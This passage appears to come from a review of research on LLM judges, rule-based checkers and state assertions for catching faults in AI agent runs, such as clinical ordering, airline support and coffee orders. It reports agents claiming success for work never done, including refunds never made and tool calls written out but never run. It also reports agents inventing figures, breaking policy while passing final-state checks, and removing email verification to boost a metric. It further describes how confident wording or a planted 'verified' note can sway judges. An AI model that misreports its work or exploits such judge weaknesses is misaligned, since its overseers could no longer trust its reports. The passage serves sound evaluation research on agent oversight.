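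Ghafouri began with 193 sound runs, 137 from two open-weight agents and 56 scripted from reference solutions. Each run had passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. She made 416 faulty copies covering eight kinds of error, including the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, and a skipped laboratory check. She made another 60 copies with harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to test whether the judges reacted to any change at all, and they mostly did not react to these edits.

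Ghafouri tested six open-weight models as judges, ranging from 8 to 120 billion parameters. The judges worked from four views, each adding to the one before. The table shows the average results when the judges were told to check each step.

| The judge reads | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
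| Plus health-record responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges shown only the answer scored about zero on errors that left it unchanged, which they had no way to detect. They also scored zero on errors that changed the answer, even though they could see the result. If an agent reports a potassium level of 4.1 when the record contains 3.1, the answer still looks reasonable, and the judge has nothing to compare it with. Mohammadi's reply-only judge did better on changed replies, mainly because agents that stopped early left a message promising to get back to the customer, which clearly didn't resolve the request. A judge therefore needs to see both the fault and the evidence that it is wrong.

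Showing judges the actual responses from the health record raised overall Δ by 0.39, from about 0.38 to 0.78. For misreported clinical values, the gain was 0.64. The tool calls alone show that the agent asked for a laboratory result, but not what the result was. Most of the overall gain probably came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 39% to 7%, so the missing responses had led judges to flag sound runs more often than to miss defects.

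When the judge saw everything, including the agent's reasoning, overall Δ was 0.75 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.80). Changing the judge's instructions while showing it the same material moved Δ by at most 0.10, a smaller effect than in Mohammadi's test. This may be because none of Ghafouri's instructions told the judge to report only faults that showed in the final answer.

The six judges scored between 0.67 and 0.81. Qwen3 8B had the lowest score, but it caught 87% of the faults and flagged 13% of the sound runs, so a model with 8 billion parameters can do this work, and size alone doesn't explain Llama 3.1 8B's failure at the support desk. The largest model, gpt-oss 120B, caught 96% of the faults but flagged 14% of the sound runs. Gemma 3 27B caught 85% of the faults, flagged only 3% of the sound runs, and had the higher Δ of the two.

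Medical training didn't help. MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 27B adapted for medicine, scored 0.73 against the original's 0.81. It also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, which every other judge caught.

### When extra material gets in the way

When judges were also shown the agent's reasoning, overall Δ fell slightly, from about 0.78 to 0.75. For misreported clinical values, it fell by 0.18, to 0.45. A likely explanation is that some judges accept the agent's fluent account of what it believed it had found instead of checking that account against the record, but Ghafouri's experiment doesn't establish the cause.

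Some judges also found the error and passed the run anyway. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that accompanied a "safe" verdict, and in nine of them the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the health record. The ordering agent's judge also left notes about problems, but the company's software didn't use them, so they never affected the gate. In Ghafouri's nine cases, the verdict itself contradicted the judge's explanation, so connecting the verdict to a gate wouldn't help.

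*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) reports a larger drop, in tests of newer and mostly stronger models on single answers instead of agent runs. Each faulty answer cited an internet technical standard that a later one had replaced. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. In some tests they also received a line from a record of which standards were still in force. The researchers deleted half of the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed some old standards as current. The table shows how many of the 24 affected answers each judge caught.

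| Judge | With the two documents | With the incomplete record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Gemini could find nearly all of these errors from the documents, but it stopped finding them when an official-looking record listed the old standard as in force. When the judges were warned that the record was incomplete, all except Gemma again caught most of the errors they had started missing, but false alarms also returned. When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, though a simple lookup in the record would have done the same.

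A judge of customer orders could face a similar problem if it were shown an automatic summary that marked the cart as "verified". The summary would help when it was right, but might stop the judge from checking the cart when it was wrong. Raw tool results are safer to add than someone else's conclusion about them, provided the results are complete.

### Rule checkers and panels of judges

Both studies compared their LLM judges with ordinary programs that check a run against fixed rules. At the support desk, the program caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, for 67% of faults overall. It missed those two types because no rule required the agent to read the refund policy or checked the wording of the reply. The 14B step-checking judge caught 86% of faults.

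Together, the judge and the program would have found 259 of the 300 faults, only two more than the judge found alone. Those two were runs that stopped early. Nearly all the faults that both missed were invented promises, which neither could reliably detect.

The clinical checker and judges complemented each other much better. The table shows the share of each fault that they caught when the judges read the full run. The benchmark's grader compares the agent's answers and orders with what the task requires.

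| Planted fault | Grader | Rule checker | Average judge | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Ignored laboratory result | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% |
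| Order reported but never placed | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong clinical code | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All 416 faults | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The grader passed all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check because the final order was still correct. It also needs reference answers, which a hospital wouldn't have for new requests. The rule checker and the judges' majority vote don't need them, and together they caught 97% of the faults. The checker found ignored results, skipped checks and missing orders that the judges sometimes passed, while the judges found wrong units and codes that the checker's rules didn't cover. Both missed roughly a dozen faults, all of them misreported values.

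The 97% is probably higher than a hospital would see. Ghafouri wrote both the rules and the faults, and the checker had access to the full health record. The checker also couldn't raise false alarms on the sound runs, because a run had to pass it to count as sound. Rules may be less reliable when agents don't follow a script. Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that required the support agent's steps in their exact order. On the scripted runs, it caught all 50 repeated lookups without a false alarm. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other eight rules had passed, most often because the agent had escalated more than once.

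Adding more judges helped less than adding rules. Combining the six clinical judges raised Δ only to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge, because the judges tended to miss the same faults. A majority vote caught 35% of misreported values, compared with 49% for the average judge. Majority voting discards a correct flag whenever most of the panel misses the fault, so it makes the hardest faults harder to catch.

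Asking one judge repeatedly was no better. Mohammadi's majority vote of three answers from the 14B model took three times as long as a single answer and caught slightly fewer faults (84% against 86%). The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those 42 cases none of the three answers flagged the run. Counting a run as faulty if at least one answer flagged it would have raised the catch rate on invented promises from 16% to 36%, with false alarms on 2% of sound runs.

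### From planted faults to real ones

Planted faults can be easier to catch than the errors an agent makes on its own. Mohammadi let Qwen2.5 14B run the support desk for 60 episodes. The rule checker and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty episodes, and in all of them the agent stopped before finishing the job. The step-checking judge caught 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read like a resolution, whereas the planted early stops always ended with a promise to get back to the customer.

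The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 episodes that the rules had passed, while the step checker flagged 4. Thirteen episodes are too few to rank the judges, and the same model was both agent and judge. Still, the results suggest that the step checker's near-perfect scores depend partly on how the faults looked. The mix of faults was also different in these episodes. The rules found only early stops, but they couldn't have detected an invented promise or a repeated lookup.

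Each faulty run in both studies contains a single planted error, whereas a real agent's mistake often leads to others. That could make real failures easier to notice, because there is more to find, or harder to trace to their origin. The judges were open models, most of them small. Gemini and GPT-5.5 were tested on internet standards, so their results don't show how often stronger models catch errors in agent runs. The tasks were also short, with six steps in the support agent's script and at most eight actions for a clinical agent.

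Every run in both studies also begins with one request and ends with one answer, so it is a single turn, however many steps it contains. The judges had to compare steps within that turn or check them against a written procedure, but they never had to remember what a customer had asked for several messages earlier. Their high scores with a full view may therefore not carry over to conversations with several turns. Testing this would require planting wrong drinks in sound conversations and measuring Δ with every turn in view.

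*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with long conversations. It used 318 simulated calls to airlines, insurers and healthcare providers, with planted violations of company rules. The calls averaged 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. Each judge read the whole conversation and the rules, then labelled every turn. Depending on the industry, Gemini 3 Pro caught 91% to 95% of the violations, GPT-5 78% to 84%, and the older GPT-4o 51% to 57%.

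These rates suggest that strong models can find many planted faults in a long conversation. But Yang and colleagues had no fault-free version of each conversation, so Δ can't be calculated. They also looked for violations that an LLM judge had missed, which should make the set harder than ordinary mistakes. In a review of GPT-5's misses, 70% came from matching the agent's reply to the wrong rule. Those errors involve comparing a turn with a document, so they don't show how well the same models compare one turn with another.

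## Why judges accept false claims of completion

An airline's support agent tells a customer that it has updated their reservation and refunded $686 to their card, but the airline's database has no record of either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls it *false success* when an agent says a task is done but the system's records show that it isn't. The customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive, so the company may not hear about the fault until then. The agent's message looks fine, as it does with invented promises and misreported clinical values.

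Advani found that LLM judges were little better than chance at telling false successes from real ones, and argues that the agent's confident closing words mislead the judges. The words do sway judges, but probably explain only part of the problem. In the study's second test, on a different benchmark, even a perfect judge would have scored no better than chance.

### How Advani found false successes

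Advani took 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The agents used eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 1,730 failed the benchmark's own check of the final state.

Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's closing message for phrases that claimed completion, such as "successfully" and "has been", and phrases that admitted failure, such as "I cannot" and "unable to process". Advani labeled the 616 runs with only claims as false successes and the 753 with only admissions as honest failures. The other 361 had both or neither. Human labels matched these labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs.

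False successes made up 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. The share was 45% for the airline and 47% for the retailer, but 3% for the telecoms company. The telecoms company's simulated customer can check the result independently, which may discourage false claims, but Advani notes that one such domain is too few to tell.

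The phrase search finds failed runs in which the agent claimed to have done something, but it doesn't show that the claim was false. Suppose a customer asks for two changes, and the agent makes only one and truthfully reports it. The run fails and the closing message contains "has been updated", so it counts as a false success. A judge has to notice that the agent didn't make the second change, since checking the agent's claim wouldn't reveal the failure.

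### Five judges, close to chance

Five models judged a sample of 295 runs. Each judgment included a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and the model's confidence in that verdict. Advani combined the two into a single suspicion score.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well suspicion scores separate false successes from successful runs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful run, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike a catch rate, AUROC doesn't depend on where a company sets the cut-off for flagging a run.

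| What Advani changed | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (whole run) | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Removed the closing message | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Added a five-point checklist | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Removed all the agent's messages | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Asked for a turn-by-turn reading | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
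| Added the full task specification | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | – |

The best combination scored 0.64, but the sample is small and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.72, so the true score could exceed 0.65. Most of the differences between rows are also small enough to be chance. Removing the closing message helped Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini most, but DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse without it. The checklist made no consistent difference.

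The task specification listed the actions the agent should have taken. Advani compares Sonnet's score with the specification (0.63) to its score without the closing message (0.64) and concludes that judges have the information but fail to use it. It is fairer to compare against scores on the whole run, because Advani added the specification to the whole run. By that comparison, Sonnet's score rose by about 0.06 and GPT-4o's by about 0.04. Still, a judge given a list of the expected actions should score much higher than 0.63.

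The turn-by-turn prompt was a poor test of careful reading. It asked the judge to write an analysis, but the system prompt told the judge to output one line and "not include any other text", so some judges may have skipped the analysis. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer models on picking the better of two answers, and GPT-5.6 was right 84.4% of the time when it gave only a verdict and 93.1% when it reasoned first. The output format can't fully explain Advani's results, though, because DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini reason before they answer and still did badly.

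### Whether confident words mislead the judge

Advani's main evidence that an agent's closing words affect judges comes from comparing false successes, where the agent failed but claimed success, with honest failures, where it admitted failing. Given one run of each kind, the judges were more suspicious of the honest failure 70% to 82% of the time.

This doesn't prove that the agent's confidence misled the judges. An admission of failure is good evidence of failure, so a judge should be more certain about runs that contain one. The judges showed the same preference when they couldn't see the closing message, so something else in the runs must have contributed. Perhaps agents that gave up had visibly done less, or had called a tool to transfer the customer to a person.

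A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix is more convincing because it changed only the agent's wording. Advani took runs where the agent had admitted failure and had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages as confident claims of success, leaving the tool calls as they were. For example, a message that the agent couldn't process a refund became an announcement that the refund had gone through. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%). The new wording must have caused those changes, though most verdicts stayed the same.

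Stronger judges seem able to ignore a bare claim of correctness, at least when told to. Subramanian told judges to disregard any remarks about grading, then added a note to the wrong answer saying that someone had verified it. The note reversed 2.3% of GPT-5.6's correct verdicts and 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's, but 77.3% of those from Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. An agent's closing message is probably harder to discount, because it describes a specific and plausible action instead of addressing the judge. Advani also tried warning judges in the prompt that agents sometimes claim completion without doing the work, but still no judge exceeded 0.65.

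### A test that a perfect judge would fail

Advani's second set of runs comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to use email, payment, shopping and other apps. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so Advani didn't have to search their messages for claims of success. Advani kept 1,879 failed runs by two types of agent that sometimes admit failure. In 1,425 of these runs (76%), the agent had written "success".

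Three of the models then judged 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. They saw a list of the agent's calls, such as a request to fetch a shopping cart, but not what the apps returned. GPT-4o had the best AUROC, 0.54, when its prompt included the hint that an agent can't complete a task that requires changes by only reading data. Sonnet 4.5's AUROC fell from 0.37 when it saw only the calls to 0.27 when it was also given the task and the same hint.

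These scores don't show that the judges fail to detect false success. The judges had to assess whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was "no" for all 200 runs. A perfect judge would therefore have rated every run equally suspicious and scored 0.5. A proper test would also include successful runs, and the same two types of agent appear to have produced 589 of them.

Advani suggests that the judges took a long series of actions as a sign of completion, but doesn't report how their scores varied with the number of calls. On the easiest tasks, false successes had fewer calls than honest failures (23 against 37 on average), and on the hardest they had more (51 against 34). A judge that favored longer runs would have trusted false successes more on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. The explanation may be right for some runs, but Advani's data don't establish it.

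### A classifier that seems to do far better

Advani also trained simple text classifiers to recognise false successes on τ²-bench. The main one counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to unusual ones, and feeds the results into a set of decision trees. It takes about a millisecond to check a run, while a judge takes four seconds.

Advani compares the classifier with the best judge, Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, for choosing which runs a person should read. When each flagged the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, the judge found 13% of the false successes and the classifier found 72%. Flagging 10% of runs at random would find about 10%. Precision was 58% for the judge and 50% for the classifier.

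These figures come from samples with very different shares of false successes. Precision times the flag rate equals the catch rate times prevalence, so prevalence works out to 45% in the judge's sample and 7% in the classifier's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of the false successes. At a prevalence of 7%, the judge would have a catch rate of about 16% and a precision of about 11%. The classifier would still catch far more false successes, but the judge would no longer have the higher precision.

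The classifier was also trained on labelled runs of the same benchmark, while the judge had only a prompt. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports that the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench contain 164 tasks in total, so Advani's runs include about 35 attempts at each task. If some attempts at a task are in the training data and others are in the test data, the classifier can learn which tasks agents tend to fail.

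Advani reports that the classifier's AUROC was lower on tasks it hadn't seen, and lower still when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. The table gives estimates of what these AUROCs mean for a reviewer who reads 10% of runs, assuming the classifier's scores are normally distributed and the prevalence is 7%.

| Checker | AUROC | False successes found |
|---|---|---|
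| Classifier, random split of runs | 0.94 | 72% |
| Classifier, new tasks | 0.83 | about 45% |
| Classifier, new domain | 0.67 | about 24% |
| Best judge | 0.64 | about 16% to 21% |

The calculation gives the reported 72% only with the AUROC from the random split, so that figure almost certainly includes tasks from the classifier's training data. On new tasks, the classifier would still find at least twice as many false successes as the judge. In a new domain, where neither has any labelled examples, the classifier would be only slightly better than the judge.

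A company could label some of its own runs. With 100 examples each of false success and honest failure from the new domain, a simpler classifier (logistic regression) improved from 0.69 to 0.83, although the one based on decision trees got worse. But if 6% of runs are false successes, reviewers would have to read about 1,600 runs to find 100. If a database check could label the runs automatically, the company could use that check instead of the classifier.

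### Whether the classifier learned the labels

More fundamentally, the classifier may have learned how Advani chose the false successes. Each had to contain a phrase that claims completion and none that admits failure, but the successful runs didn't go through this filter. A classifier can therefore score well by spotting the phrases, without learning what separates a false claim from a true one. This classifier's most important features include "has been", "successfully", "refund of" and "i cannot", which all closely match Advani's search patterns.

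Advani reports several controls. Removing the 30 most important features lowered AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939, but more than 1,800 others remained, and some of those probably carry the same information. Training on everything except the closing message still gave 0.924, which is better evidence because that message determined the labels. But this score is close to those from the random split, so the classifier may have been recognising tasks.

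The remaining control is AppWorld, where the labels don't depend on the agent's language and a classifier reached 0.95 on new tasks. But the classifier was separating false successes from honest failures, so it was predicting whether the agent had written "success" or "fail" in the database, which can be read directly from the field.

The classifier flagged 10 of the 50 honest failures whose closing messages had been rewritten to claim success. By the study's own definition, all 50 had become false successes, so the 10 flags were correct and the 40 misses were errors. Advani instead counts the 10 flags as evidence of vulnerability. The result suggests that confident phrases alone don't trigger the classifier, which weakens the objection about labels. It also suggests that the classifier misses most false successes that differ from the ones in its training data.

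The controls make it unlikely that the classifier only repeats the search patterns, but they don't show how much of its score depends on those patterns. A better test would apply the same phrase filter to the successful runs and use only new tasks.

### Newer judges on the same benchmark

All five of Advani's judges date from 2024 or 2025. Bodhwani and colleagues, at Amazon, used newer ones on about 3,700 airline and retail runs from τ²-bench. Claude Opus 4.8 read each run, including the tool calls and the customer's goal, and rated the service from 1 to 7, giving priority to whether the agent followed policy and resolved the request. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.73. Of the runs it rated 5 or higher, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all runs.

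Opus 4.8's score is better than any in Advani's study, but it covers every kind of failure, including honest ones that a judge can recognise easily. The overall AUROC for two kinds of failure is the average of the scores for each kind, weighted by how common they are. If half the failures were false successes, a judge that scored 0.64 on those and 0.82 on the rest would get 0.73 overall. The result therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is better at detecting false success. Applying Advani's phrase search to the same transcripts would help to show whether it is.

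The study gives clearer evidence that a pleasant conversation is a poor indicator of whether the agent did the work. A judge that rated how satisfying each conversation felt, without seeing the tool calls or the goal, had an AUROC of 0.49. Three people who rated 150 conversations for satisfaction did no better, at 0.44. The agent had failed in 23 of the 40 conversations they found satisfying. One version of the agent never completed a task because the researchers cut off every run after six steps, yet people gave it an average of 4.64 out of 7, higher than seven of the eight working versions.

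### Credit for work that never happened

Judges also give credit to agents that have plainly done nothing useful. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 42 models on tasks such as searching the web and writing the answer to a file. A judge based on Qwen3.5-VL-Plus scored 4,096 of the runs, alone or together with automatic checks. Simple rules then flagged 182 positive scores that had little evidence behind them, for example because the agent had called no tools. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed these scores and rejected 143 of them.

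| What the judge gave credit for | Runs |
|---|---|
| Agent repeated itself until it ran out of room | 86 |
| Answer that appeared only in the judge's rubric | 26 |
| Tool call that the agent wrote out but never made | 20 |
| Incomplete or garbled output | 7 |
| Run that timed out | 4 |

Tool calls that the agent writes out as text but never runs are the closest to false success. In one case, the agent had to save an answer to a file. It wrote what looked like a command to save the right answer, but never ran it. The judge gave full marks even though the file didn't exist.

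The rubric errors show that a judge given the correct answer can mistakenly credit the agent with it, although having the answer otherwise tends to help. One task asked for unusual values in a table. The agent replied that there weren't any, but the rubric listed two, and the judge praised the agent for finding both.

The judge may have accepted false claims partly because it read only a summary of each run and the final files, whereas Opus 4.6 read the complete record. The agents matter too, since small models running on a single graphics card produced 124 of the 143 cases, including all the loops and imaginary tool calls. A company that uses a strong commercial model would probably see few of these.

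The 143 cases are 3.5% of the scores that involved the judge, but this isn't the judge's error rate. Liu and colleagues audited only positive scores that broke one of their rules, so they would have missed a run with real tool calls and a wrong result. The airline agent's refund could easily be such a run, since the agent may have looked up the reservation and made several real calls before announcing a payment it never made.

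## Checks that compare state across turns

A program that looked up the customer's payments would have caught the airline agent's missing $686 refund, however confident the agent's message sounded. A similar program can catch many cross-turn defects if it records the state of an order after every turn and compares each record with the earlier ones. But it catches only defects that someone has written a check for, and an agent can break a rule and still leave the order in the correct state. In one study of airline and retail agents, an LLM judge found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that had ended in the correct state.

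### A record of the order after every turn

Zhang and colleagues list what a judge needs in order to compare turns: the cart before and after each turn, the order that the agent last offered to place (the open proposal), the allergies the customer has declared, and whether the agent has escalated the conversation to a person. For the customer who asked for a flat white and got a latte, the record would look like this:

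| After turn | Cart | Open proposal | Allergies | Escalated | Order placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (asks for a flat white) | Flat white, $6 | Flat white, $6 | None | No | None |
| 2 (asks about caffeine) | Flat white, $6 | Flat white, $6 | None | No | None |
| 3 (asks about a latte) | Flat white, $6 | Flat white, $6 | None | No | None |
| 4 (confirms) | Latte, $6.50 | None | None | No | Latte, $6.50 |

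The messages and tool calls in turn 4 are consistent with each other, but the table shows that the drink changed. Three assertions, here in pseudocode, would automate the comparison.

```
for each turn t:

    # Phantom item
    for each item added to the cart during t:
        fail unless the customer has asked for that item

    # Unconfirmed order
    if the agent placed an order during t:
        fail unless the customer's message in t confirms it
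        fail unless the order matches the proposal open before t

    # Ignored allergy
    if the agent placed an order during t:
        for each item in the order:
            fail if the item contains a declared allergen
```

The latte order fails the phantom-item check because the customer never asked for a latte, and it fails the unconfirmed-order check because the agent had proposed a flat white. It passes the allergy check because the list is empty.

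If the customer declared a dairy allergy while confirming, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' scripts, and the agent ordered the flat white, only the allergy check would fail. The program has to add dairy to the list before it runs that check, or it will compare the order with an empty list. The company also has to decide whether to allow the order if the agent warns the customer and the customer still wants the drink, because the check as written would fail that order too.

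The comparisons are simple, but filling in the record can be difficult. The customer mentioned a latte in turn 3, so a program that searched for the word might wrongly conclude that they had asked for one. In a scripted test, the program can take the requested items from the script. With real customers, a language model would probably have to decide what they asked for. It could get this wrong, although the question is much narrower than whether the whole conversation went well. Similarly, if the agent maintains the allergy list and forgets to add dairy, the check will pass, so a separate program should build the list from the customer's messages.

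### What the assertions would miss

Suppose the agent says in turn 2 that a flat white contains 130 mg of caffeine, then says in turn 3 that a latte is stronger because a flat white contains only 80 mg. The customer confirms, and the agent orders the flat white. A reader comparing the two turns can see that at least one of the caffeine figures is wrong. But the cart, proposal, allergy list and escalation flag are all correct, so every assertion passes.

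The unconfirmed-order check runs only when the agent places an order, so catching Lumivate's incident of refused orders would have required the opposite check, that a confirmation leads to an order. None of the three assertions uses the escalation flag. A fourth could use it to check that the agent resumes normal service after a customer withdraws a request to speak to a person.

### Comparing only the final state

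*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler check, which examines the database only at the end of a run, to score agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A run passes if the final database is identical to the one the task's author specified and the agent's messages contain any figures the user needed.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If the shop allows only one of these, she will choose whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The run passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and the agent's messages include "54.04" and "41.64". This check requires no judgement, but it works only if the task has one correct outcome. To find ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined the ones that agents rarely completed.

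A comparison of end states would pass a correct order that the customer never confirmed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of an agent processing a return without asking the user to confirm. *τ-bench* catches every wrong end state if the expected one is specified correctly, but its score is weak evidence of whether the agent followed the rules.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) estimated how often this matters. They ran three models on the *τ-bench* tasks, four times per task, and had GPT-5 judge each run using the full transcript, the policy the agent was supposed to follow and the correct answer. A run passed their stricter test only if it reached the right outcome and met six conditions: the agent had to follow the policy, describe it correctly, report data accurately, do what it claimed to have done, respect the user's wishes and answer the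 user's questions.

| Agent | Tasks | Right outcome | Right outcome, no violation | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

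On the retail tasks, Mistral scores higher than Kimi when only the final state is checked, but lower when rule violations also count. A company choosing between them by final state alone would have picked Mistral, which broke more rules.

The judge's flags seem reliable. Cao and colleagues read all 131 successful airline runs that it flagged for a violation and confirmed about 124 (95%). Nobody appears to have checked the successful runs that the judge passed, so its catch rate is unknown and the true share of violations could be higher. GPT-5's own 27% is the least certain figure, because a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

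The violations also vary in seriousness. Mistral invented flight details and got refund sums wrong. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action after the user had confirmed it and then never called the tool, much like the ordering agent's refusals. A state assertion on the booking records could expose that failure. False statements about the policy or the data would need some other check, and they made up 35% of the violations in GPT-5's airline runs, 55% in Mistral's and 65% in Kimi's.

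Hidden violations also occur outside *τ-bench*. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Of 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. In 164 of those 254 runs, the agent lacked a permission it needed, most often because the patient hadn't consented. If the system records when a patient consents, an assertion could check for that consent before the agent shares the patient's information.

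*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark that adds some of the missing checks. Each task lists the changes the agent must make, the side effects it must avoid and what it must tell the user. These requirements cover more than the final database, but someone has to write them for every task.

### Keeping track of what the agent has said

*SKG-Eval* could catch the caffeine contradiction because it records statements. After each turn, a language model breaks the agent's reply into short facts, such as "flat white, contains, 130 mg of caffeine". A program adds these to a graph of everything said so far and compares each new fact with earlier ones about the same subject. If two facts describe nearly the same relation but give different numbers, the program reports a contradiction and shows both facts. Other rules look for negations and opposites, such as "increases" and "reduces".

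A checker also shouldn't treat a user's change of mind as an error. If the user says "change that to a latte", the program leaves the old choice out of the comparison. The ordering agent's assertions would need a similar rule.

The researchers compared their method with GPT-4o as a judge, giving GPT-4o only the current turn in one test and the preceding conversation as well in another. The table shows the F1 scores out of 100.

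| Checker | Changed numbers | Negations | Average of five types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, current turn only | 34 | 49 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o, with earlier turns | 47 | 62 | 60.4 |
| *SKG-Eval* | 71 | 89 | 79.8 |

Giving GPT-4o the earlier turns raised its average by about 13 points, and the graph scored another 19 points higher. The graph cost $0.71 per 1,000 turns, compared with $27.10 for GPT-4o with the earlier turns.

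The test setup favours the graph, however. The researchers wrote the six test sessions themselves, each to exercise one of their program's mechanisms, and GPT-4o is a 2024 model. F1 also depends on how common the faults are. If a third of the test items were faulty, a judge that flagged every item would score 50, so the 47.8 may reflect no ability to detect faults. The results are decent evidence that the earlier turns help, but they only weakly suggest that a graph would beat a current judge.

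The method also depends on how well the language model extracts the facts. If the model dropped the sizes from "a large flat white contains 130 mg" and "a small one contains 80 mg", the program would report a false contradiction. The researchers say that faulty extraction is among the most common causes of error.

A bigger problem for an ordering agent is that the graph contains only what was said in the conversation. If the agent kept telling the customer "one flat white" while its cart tool stored a latte, its statements would be consistent but the order would be wrong. The graph and the state assertions would each catch faults that the other can't.

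### Looking at the system itself

A checker can also inspect the system the agent has changed, instead of relying on a transcript. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested how much difference this makes. An agent repeatedly edited a website to persuade more visitors to sign up. A simulator counted sign-ups, and the researchers isolated it so the agent couldn't read or alter the count.

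One study compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an edit: trusting the agent, asking a stronger model that read the files and the changes, and checking whether sign-ups had risen. Each method was tested in three runs of six edits. The agent said every edit was an improvement, but 56% of its edits failed to increase sign-ups.

The stronger model rejected 60% of the unhelpful edits (its catch rate) and 37.5% of the helpful ones (its false-alarm rate). It accepted about nine edits, four of which reduced sign-ups. The method that checked the count accepted no unhelpful edits, but this was guaranteed because the count also defined which edits were unhelpful.

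A control experiment by Park and Choi is more informative. They gave the agent a different goal that anyone could check by reading the files. The goal was a page with a form, an email field, a submit button, three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge made no mistakes on this task, so its errors on the sign-up task probably came from missing information rather than careless reading.

This pilot had very few runs, and a judge of an ordering agent has better evidence. A judge can't tell from a web page how many people will sign up, but it can usually tell from a cart tool's response what is in the cart. A judge that sees every tool result may need no other access. Checking the real system matters more when those results could be wrong, for example if the order tool reports success but the café never receives the order.

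Real measurements can mislead too. In one run, the agent removed the step that verified users' email addresses, which increased sign-ups. The edit looked like an improvement by sign-up count alone, but the judge that read the files rejected it because it would let in unverified users.

A more flexible option is to make the judge an agent too, with tools to inspect the work. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Agent-as-a-Judge* on 55 software tasks with 365 requirements in total. One kind of requirement was to save images of a certain size in a certain folder, which a judge with tools can check by opening the folder. The agent judge's verdicts agreed with the consensus of three human experts about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for an ordinary LLM judge.

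The 70% agreement rate is only seven points higher than a judge would have achieved by calling every requirement unmet, because the experts found that the three coding agents had met only 37% of the requirements on average. The 90% agreement rate does imply a high catch rate. Even if every disagreement were an unmet requirement that the judge had passed, it would still have caught about 84% of the unmet requirements. Its false-alarm rate could be as high as about 27%, if every disagreement were instead a met requirement that it had marked unmet.

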